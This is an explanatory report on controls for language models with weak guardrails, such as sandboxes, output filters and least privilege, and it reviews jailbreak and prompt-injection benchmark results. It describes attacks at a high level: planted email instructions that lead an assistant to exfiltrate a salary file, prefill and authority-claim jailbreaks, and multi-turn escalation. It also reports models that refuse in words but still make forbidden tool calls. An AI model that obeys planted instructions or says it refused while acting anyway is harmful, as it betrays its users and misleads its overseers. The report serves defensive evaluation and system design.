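# Sandboxing, output filtering and architectural supervision for language models with weak guardrails

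## Why a weak model needs controls outside itself

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations increasingly connect these models to tools such as a mailbox, a file store or an environment for running code. A model connected in this way is called an agent, and each request it makes to use a tool is a tool call. Models vary a good deal in how easily an outsider can get them to give harmful answers or use their tools against their owners, and some organisations deploy a model that is easy to manipulate in these ways. Often it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run on their own machines. The standard advice is to add safeguards outside the model, chiefly output filters, sandboxes around the code it runs, and components that decide which of its actions take effect.

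### Intrinsic guardrails and how they fail

Intrinsic guardrails are the refusals and resistance to manipulation that a model learns in training. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further on how to respond. The usual methods for this second stage include tuning on example instructions and reinforcement learning from human feedback (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, 2026). *DataShield* (2026) describes the aim as a model that follows its users' instructions while refusing harmful requests. Training creates these guardrails by making a refusal more probable after a request for, say, a poison recipe. It does not install a rule that the model cannot break.

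Safety training often changes a model only shallowly. *SafeThinker* (2026), citing earlier work by Qi and colleagues, describes training that mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer. After that, given the same preceding text, the probabilities are nearly the same as before safety training. An attacker who gets the model past the opening words of a refusal therefore faces something close to the model before safety training. Later training can also weaken the guardrail, as *DataShield* notes. Anyone can do that training on a model with open weights, including a deployer who weakens the guardrail unintentionally while training the model to handle the firm's paperwork better.

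A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology attributes hand-made jailbreaks to two causes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025). The first is competing objectives, where the attacker uses the model's training to be obliging to overcome its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a request takes a form that the model understands but its safety training never covered.

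In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a model's input, often in a document or web page, that divert the model from its task. People confuse it with jailbreaking often enough that the developer Simon Willison wrote a post to separate the two terms (Willison (2024)). In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas planted instructions come from a third party and the user is frequently the victim. NIST calls this third-party kind indirect prompt injection, because it also has a "direct" kind in which the user injects the instructions.

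### An office assistant with no controls

In a 2023 talk included in the blog series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison imagined an assistant called Marvin that could read, summarise and answer email. In his example, a stranger sends Marvin's owner an email that asks Marvin for the owner's password-reset emails.

A firm might give an employee a better-equipped Marvin, an office assistant that runs on an easily manipulated open-weight model. The assistant reads incoming email, opens files on the shared drive, runs code to process them, and sends messages in the employee's name. One morning the employee asks for a summary of the overnight email. One message is from a stranger, who tells the assistant, in the middle of ordinary business text, to send a confidential salary file to an outside address.

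With no controls in place, the program around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails into one input. The planted sentence resembles the requests the model was trained to carry out, so the model outputs a tool call to open the salary file. The program executes the call because the assistant works with the employee's permissions, which cover that file. The program then adds the file's contents to the input. A second tool call sends them to the stranger, and the mail server handles the email as a normal message from a normal account. The model then writes the summary, and the employee who reads it may not notice the attack.

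An attacker can steal data through an email assistant without a password or a bug in the mail program if the assistant has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, but an assistant that cannot send anything out can still do other damage, such as deleting a shared drive.

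The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built test tasks much like this case, including one in which planted text tells an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that testers could frequently get the agent to follow the malicious instructions in these tasks. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the result doesn't measure how well the best current models resist such attacks, but that model was one of the more resistant ones at the time.

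### One stream of text

A language model cannot simply notice that a sentence came from a stranger. David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model doesn't allow this separation because it has only one input and, internally, "there is only ever 'next token'".

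Developers label each part of a model's input as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give a tool's text less authority than a user's. But the labels are part of the same input as the text they mark. As Willison points out, the model receives a list of integers, and any difference between instruction and data has to be represented as a pattern in that list.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models are poor at telling a user's text from a tool's output when both are written in the same style. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the probe could learn nothing else. They then took text written in the manner of a user and labelled it as a tool's output,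 as a stranger's email would be when an agent reads it. On average, the probes still gave a 76–88% probability that it was user text and no more than 20% that it was a tool's, so the models were identifying the text by its style despite the label. This confusion also predicted the outcome of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the planted command registered least as the user's, and 70% where it registered most.

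Ye and colleagues probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their account of the internals may not apply to the largest models, but it fits their attack results. Plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against most of the models they tested, and 26% of the time against the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. An attack designed to exploit models' confusion about where text comes from succeeded 56–70% of the time against every model. They conclude that models that resist injections have mostly memorised what known attacks look like and have not learned to track the source of text.

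This may be true only of present designs. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes encoding instructions and data differently as text enters the network, and reports better separation of the two even without special safety training. But a deployer choosing among existing models cannot wait for such designs, and better separation still falls short of a guarantee. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 conference talk, the security consultant Brauchler gives a safer working assumption, that a model deserves exactly as much trust as its least trusted input. An assistant that reads email from anyone would then deserve no more trust than a stranger.

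### What a substitute has to achieve

In information security, a safeguard that stands in for a missing one is called a compensating control. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines these as controls that an organisation employs in lieu of the ones in its standard baselines and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". For example, a small organisation that cannot divide a sensitive duty between two people might audit more often or screen its staff more strictly. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* requires the organisation to explain why the expected control was impossible and how the substitute meets the same need, and to assess and accept the risk that comes with the substitute. An organisation cannot use compensating controls to avoid a requirement, and it may need several to replace one control.

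NIST wrote these rules for information systems in general, so applying them to a language model is an analogy, but a useful one because it identifies what to measure. The firm lacks a model that would have ignored the stranger's email. A compensating control has to make the salary file about as unlikely to reach the stranger as it would be with such a model, even if the firm's own model still acts on the email.

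The guardrails that a weak model lacks do not fully protect a strong model either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that planted instructions succeed against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapt to the defence. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that hid the theft of login credentials among routine setup steps, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so they are weak evidence about attacks in general, but the model's defences had nothing anomalous to detect because the instruction came from the real user. Matching a strong model's guardrails therefore leaves some risk, and David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

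### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. If an attack has probability p of succeeding and causes damage D when it does, the expected loss is p × D, and a control can reduce either factor.

Researchers estimate p with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test. This rate depends heavily on the test. A static benchmark uses a set of attacks fixed in advance, while in an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to get past it.

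Blast radius is the usual term for the upper limit of D, the most damage a compromised system could do with the access it has. To find it, Brauchler suggests replacing every model in the design with an attacker and asking what that attacker could reach. In the office assistant's place, an attacker could reach far more than the salary file: the employee's whole mailbox, every file the employee can open, and whatever the code environment touches. The attacker could also damage the employee's reputation with everyone in the address book.

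The two factors need separate attention because an average success rate doesn't show how much harm each attack could do. In CAISI's tests, one set of five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than the average, but it is obviously the one to worry about. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection a filter gives. Suppose a filter halves the assistant's chance of obeying a malicious email, from 20% to 10%. If the stranger sends ten emails and each is an independent try, the chance that at least one works falls only from 89% to 65%. If the assistant has no means of opening a salary file, more emails don't put that file at greater risk.

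The controls fall on different parts of this. An output filter, a rule or classifier that checks what a model has produced before it reaches a user or another program, lowers the chance that a successful manipulation turns into harm. A sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks running code can reach, limits the damage, usually together with an egress control, a limit on where the system may send data. Architectural supervision, a design in which a component outside the model decides which of its proposed actions take effect, works on both factors, because a hijacked model can then accomplish only what the component lets through. (In its strictest form that component is a reference monitor, small and tamper-proof, which checks every action against a policy.)

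All of these controls can reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with its defences on. For example, blocking an assistant from sending messages stops it from emailing out a salary file, but also stops it from replying to customers.

### Harm by text and harm by action

The leaked file is an example of harm through an action, but the same assistant could also do harm through text. Suppose an employee jailbreaks it and gets workable instructions for making a poison. The harm begins when the wrong person reads them. A sandbox doesn't help, because no code ran, and an egress control doesn't help, because the answer went to the user it was meant for. Of the controls above, the output filter is the one suited to this case. The sandbox, the egress control and the supervising component can all act on the file leak, but a filter helps there only if it inspects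 tool calls and outgoing messages as well as replies.

The line between the two kinds depends on the surrounding software. NIST mentions attacks that leak data through images in a model's formatted answer. The answer itself is text, but a program that displays it may fetch the image from an outside server, and that request can include the leaked data.

A model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to how it acts when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected records or skipped an authorisation. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call under ordinary prompting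 when tools were available. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, although it refused 75% of harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest, but this makes it look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The wording of the requests changed along with the tools, so phrasing may explain part of the gap, but a rate of 52% is still a serious problem.

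Models sometimes refuse a request in writing but make the forbidden tool call anyway. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful retrieval calls that open-weight models made came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same pattern in stronger models. When the prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in words. A filter that checked only the written reply would miss these calls.

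Prompts that stress safety narrow the gap but don't close it. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, such a prompt lowered the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, but for Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%. Repairs inside the model have so far had side effects. Gupta and colleagues could nearly eliminate unsafe calls by amplifying the internal signal associated with refusal, but only at strengths that also suppressed legitimate tool use or garbled the output. In a small trial in *Before Retrieval Begins*, extra training on written refusals made Llama-3.2-3B accept fewer harmful requests, but also cut its tool use on benign requests to 80.7%.

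## How the robustness of models is tested

A robustness test needs a list of harmful goals, an attacker that pursues them and a judge that decides whether each attempt worked. The attacker can be a fixed set of prompts, a person or another language model, and the judge is usually a fixed rule or a model. These choices affect the result so much that a score means little unless they are stated. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.5%, 2%, 11% and 63% in four of the tests below.

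Jailbreak tests cover attacks by the user, such as an employee who tries to get a poison recipe from an office assistant, while prompt injection tests cover attacks by third parties, such as a stranger who puts instructions in an email to the assistant.

### One message or a whole conversation

The simplest jailbreak test sends a model one message and scores the reply. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran this test for the networking company Cisco on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 prompts, drawn at random from a private collection, with no follow-up. The attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time on average.

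The researchers then tested multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message. The attacker might start with innocent questions and escalate, or rephrase a request after a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, served as the attacker, using five strategies to pursue 96 harmful aims in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. The average success rate rose to 64.21%.

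| Model | Success with one message | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The order of the models changes too. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tie on single messages but differ by almost 15 points in conversation, and Gemma goes from fourth worst to best. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities, since Google stressed safety in Gemma's documentation while Meta left much of it to whoever deploys Llama. Another possible explanation is that Gemma 3 1B, by far the smallest model in the group, is too small to follow a long manipulation to its end. Comparing several sizes from one family, which Chang and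 colleagues list as future work, would help settle this.

The conversation figures are rough because GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the attacks and the test had only 499 conversations, about 62 per model. That is enough to distinguish 87% from 26%, but not from 86%. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells guardrail products, used its own testing product here, and recommends third-party guardrails in the same report.

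Closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, show the same instability. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Between the two tests, it rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

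Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of single prompts, the fourth-worst result, but had the best score of all in conversation. A buyer who looked only at the single-prompt test would have rejected the model that best resisted persistent attackers. Settings also affect the results. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst conversation score, 88.30%, with its reasoning mode off, but scored 43.47% with it on.

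A closed model can therefore have weak guardrails too. But the two Cisco studies used different prompts, so their percentages don't show how much weaker open models are. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly because those prompts tended to work, so their rates measure how models perform against difficult prompts and don't predict how often real users will succeed.

### Known attacks and tailored attacks

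In September 2025, CAISI ran the same tests on three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, so the results don't strictly compare open models with closed ones.

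The announcement is partly political, quoting the US Commerce Secretary as calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous, so its findings are worth checking against another source. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for the research organisation FAR.AI and reported the results in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under three different attacks, it complied 98–100% of the time in every domain and kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

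One of the three attacks was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. The second used a claim that the user had special authority. The third supplied the beginning of the model's answer, which is where shallow safety training leaves a model most exposed. The second and third require access to the system message, and the third also requires the ability to write part of the reply. An employee using an ordinary chat window has neither, so a firm that hosts the model can close off both of these routes, but not the first, which only requires sending a message.

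Some open-weight models do better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI planted attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on each model in a trial round, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it was more willing than the American models to answer sensitive biology questions. It also never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, which is consistent with the gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do with tools.

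Public attacks are an easy test because developers can train against them, so CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American models. This part of the evaluation covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way, so it is weak evidence for a ranking.

Tailoring attacks to a model can make them far more successful. In its earlier tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that its staff and British colleagues developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks.

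By mid-2025 the fixed attacks in early prompt injection benchmarks had stopped working on frontier models, and by autumn 2026 attacks from human competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection. They built an attacker from teams of AI agents that propose texts to plant, see how the target responds, and share notes on what works.

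Unusually, the attacker's goal in their 100 scenarios is harmless but irrelevant to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make the agent record someone's vital signs. A model might refuse to steal a file because theft looks wrong, yet still be unable to ignore a stranger's instructions. Using a harmless goal tests for that inability separately, but the results don't measure rates of theft or sabotage.

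Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attackers could succeed against even the most robust models, and that every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had remarkably low resistance. In CAISI's test, no public attack could hijack GLM-5.3's predecessor. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tests differ, but a deployer should not take resistance to public attacks as a sign that a model will withstand a determined attacker.

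### A competition among human attackers

People find attacks that automated systems miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week public competition in prompt injection, run by the security company Gray Swan with a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Each scenario froze an agent mid-task and gave the attacker one slot to fill, such as the body of an email. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

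Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and broke every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they include every half-formed idea that a participant tried. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked is a better guide to what a persistent attacker can do. At least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5, and in every scenario that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 faced. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace for all models, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

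The attackers had an advantage because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a stranger emailing the office assistant would have to guess. But they had only one turn with the agent, so the test did not measure what a longer exchange could achieve.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the others, whereas none of those that had broken the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore doesn't need to study a weak model, and can reuse attacks developed against a stronger one.

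Capability was a poor predictor of robustness across the 13 models. Higher scores on a science exam went with slightly fewer successful attacks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. How the developer trained the model seemed to matter more. Newer models are not necessarily more robust either. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

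Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models competed, co-wrote the competition paper. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it hard for anyone to favour a particular developer during the contest.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

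1 − (1 − p)^k

The earlier calculation about ten malicious emails used this formula. Real attempts are often not independent, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much that matters. For the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model, Gray Swan tested injections that had already worked on several models and measured their success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares the measured rates, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with two calculations.

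| Attempts | Measured | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of scenarios never fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Assuming that attempts are independent predicts the results fairly well at ten attempts but badly at a hundred. A possible reason, modelled in the last column, is that 37% of scenarios can't be broken and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. After many attempts, nearly all the breakable scenarios have been broken, so further attempts add almost nothing. Three data points can't prove this, and a better attacker might well break some of that 37%. The explanation still illustrates that attempts are correlated. A failure is evidence that the scenario is hard to break, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

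Success rates also flatten over repeated attempts in other tests. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, succeeded against Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 0.3% of the time on one attempt and 10.0% of the time within 200 attempts, with the model's extended reasoning on. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 200 would be about 45%. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each in its 2025 tests, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached practically 100% if the attempts were independent.

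With a weak model, the attacker's chance of success may not plateau over repeated attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model, on summarising tasks with a planted instruction to call a tool. Repeated attempts were close to independent, and the estimated chance of at least one success was 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. If the attacker kept resending the same text, the estimate was still 93.6% after ten. These results cover one model and one kind of task, but a deployer of such a model should use the formula as it stands and not count on a plateau.

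The best current models have improved a great deal. In July 2026 Anthropic reported results from a newer Gray Swan test. It had stopped using the one in the table because its models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, but it ran Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include some, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude.

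Repeated attempts still make an attack more likely to succeed. When Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, only 0.56% of the attempts worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the scenarios. The number of scenarios broken matters more to a firm that receives email from anyone, unless the firm can detect or limit repeated attempts.

### What a score leaves out

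Most of these tests measure a model, not the product a firm would build with it. Conley and Chang state that their figures don't describe deployed products with system prompts, content filters or custom controls. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' added safeguards, as the public gets them, and the open-weight models without any, as a firm would download them. This comparison is sensible for a buyer, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the added safeguards.

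Tests of a model inside its surrounding software are rarer. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of DeepSeek's agent software under prompt injection, and the attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of them. That rate is far below FAR.AI's figures for a DeepSeek model without such software, but FAR.AI tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, so the difference can't be attributed to the software.

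The judging method can also affect the score. A second method applied to the same DeepSeek runs gave nearly the same rate of full success, 5.3%, but put partial compliance at 7.3% instead of 2.0%. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, and a rule-based check 15.4%. Differences of a few percentage points between models in separate studies may therefore come from the judging alone.

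Developers publish different kinds of results, which makes comparison harder. In a mid-2026 survey of four developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how the success of attacks rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, Meta used the public benchmark AgentDojo, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

An attack success rate also leaves out the blast radius, which depends on what the firm lets the model reach.

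## What is recommended for models that score poorly

A firm whose model does badly in these tests can find plenty of advice, but little of it depends on the score. Evaluators, government agencies and security consultants mostly recommend the same safeguards for every language model, and stronger ones where a system handles sensitive data or can take serious actions. Only Cisco attaches thresholds to test results, and exceeding one triggers human review rather than a specific control.

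### Advice from evaluators

After testing eight open-weight models, Chang and colleagues advised organisations to train models further on attacks, add guardrails (filters outside the model) that take the whole conversation into account, monitor for anomalous interactions in real time, and hold regular red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. They also advised deployers to write strict system prompts, limit the rate of requests, log inputs and outputs where appropriate, and restrict the model's connections to other systems. Finally, they warned against using a model's output to automate other services where this could affect security, which, taken literally, would rule out the office assistant.

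The paper gives all eight models the same list of recommendations and sets no score at which any of them becomes necessary. The scores do affect which models it prioritizes. It calls Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B high-priority candidates for security upgrades because attacks on both succeeded much more often in conversation than with one message. It also recommends extra guardrails against the kinds of threat that a given model handles badly.

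In their later study of closed models, Conley and Chang propose two thresholds. An organisation should review a model before deployment if its attack success rates for single prompts and for conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points in either direction. It could also hold back a new release if the success rate of any of the most effective types of attack has risen by more than 3 points since the previous release.

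The 15-point rule detects inconsistency, not weakness. It flags Nova 2 Lite, the model that best resisted attacks in conversation, because it did much worse on single prompts, but a model that failed 80% of each test would pass.

Conley and Chang chose the 3-point threshold to exceed the largest margin of error for any model's single-prompt score, which was ±2.11 points. That margin applies to a full set of 2,006 prompts, but each type of attack accounts for only some of them. With 200 prompts and a 30% success rate, the margin would be about ±6 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be noise. Neither number is based on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

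Conley and Chang also suggest that buyers ask vendors for both success rates, or commission their own tests in conversation. This advice may be more useful than either threshold.

CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resists attacks but left deployers to decide what to do about the results. It warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

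### What developers leave to the deployer

Some developers of open-weight models expect the deployer to add safeguards. Chang and colleagues quote Meta as saying that developers using Llama are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral as acknowledging that Large-2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Neither statement specifies which safeguards to add or which test results would make them necessary.

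Chang and colleagues cite jailbreak refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% from the model card OpenAI released with gpt-oss-20b. They consider these rates roughly consistent with their own findings, but that is true only of their single-message test. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded far more often, so a deployer who relied on the model card would underestimate how much protection the model needs.

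Chang and colleagues found no acknowledgement of safety or security in the technical reports for the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral models. They advise organisations to find out what a developer prioritised before choosing its model. This is sensible because a firm that picks a more resistant model has fewer weaknesses to compensate for.

### Advice from security bodies and consultants

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the same advice for all language models, arguing that every current one is "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. They should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that limits what the system can do. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more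 privileges than that person. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attempt.

David C is wary of filters that block known malicious phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives the most detailed advice. Its *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) contains 35 recommendations, several of which are stricter when the stakes are higher. An AI system must not carry out critical actions automatically, such as bank transactions or changes to a firewall. If the system handles uncontrolled input such as email, ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automated actions. Services open to the public need extra checks. ANSSI also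 recommends testing a model's robustness before deployment, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't vary the other controls according to the result.

ANSSI later wrote a paper with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) on zero trust, a security approach in which no user or component gets access merely because it is inside the system. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, the paper has six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. It prescribes no specific technologies. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary of the paper, adds that people should supervise critical decisions.

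BSI has also published a guide to evasion attacks, which include prompt injection. ayedo's *BSI* describes countermeasures at four levels of a system, including filters before and after the model. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* notes that these measures make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity.

The best-known list of risks for applications built on language models comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, which published the third version of its top ten in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is still first. Excessive agency, which covers systems with more power to act than they should have, is third according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists recommended mitigations including guardrails,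 output validation and least-privilege tool access, which gives each component only the access its task requires. OWASP ranks the risks to applications, not the models inside them. It has a separate list for agents, and in September it announced an Agent Control Standard for securing them (OWASP, 2026).

NIST's frameworks are less useful for choosing controls. According to Conley and Chang, the AI Risk Management Framework and its profile for generative AI call for adversarial testing but don't specify whether the tests should use single messages or conversations. A pass mark would mean little without that detail.

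Two groups of professional testers give more practical advice. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* describes the flaws NVIDIA's testers find most often in AI applications and how to fix them. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, compares a language model to an overconfident intern whom outsiders can easily manipulate. An employer can train the intern better, but the only sure way to prevent embezzlement is to withhold access to the money.

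The table compares the main recommendations. A dash means that the source does not mention the control.

| Source | Filtering | Sandboxing | Least privilege | Human approval | Logging | Refusing the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Input and output | – | Restrict connections to other systems | – | Where appropriate | No automation that affects security |
| David C | Wary of blocking known phrases | – | Match the author of the text | – | Enough to spot suspicious activity | If the remaining risk is intolerable |
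| ANSSI, 2024 guide | Input and output | Isolate the whole system | Check authorisation for each resource | For critical actions | All processing | Critical code; sensitive data in public AI tools |
| ANSSI and BSI | Input and output | Yes | Limit access rights | For critical decisions | Monitoring and reporting | Not among the six principles |
| NVIDIA | Output and retrieved documents | For generated code | Each user's own document permissions | – | – | Avoid running generated code |
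| NCC Group | Only as a supplement | – | Match the least trusted input | Before changes to data | – | Tasks that ordinary code can do |

All six recommend limiting what the model can reach. They disagree more about filters. Chang and colleagues make filters a major part of their advice, while NCC Group considers them supplementary and blames reliance on them for many insecure systems.

### What the advice rests on

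The evidence that models fail is much stronger than the evidence that these safeguards work. Chang and colleagues measured attacks on models but did not test the guardrails they recommend. They also cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat most of 12 defences over 90% of the time, which should make a buyer cautious about guardrails too. Chang and colleagues write in their disclaimer that the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions", which Cisco sells.

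NVIDIA bases its advice on assessments of dozens of applications, and NCC Group on its own security tests. Their experience is relevant because both examined whole applications, but neither reports how often each flaw appeared or how much a fix reduced successful attacks. NCC Group also sells security assessments and advertises them at the end of its article.

Other sellers also criticise filters. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski of Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, argue that companies need broader testing and monitoring. They support the argument with examples but no measurements.

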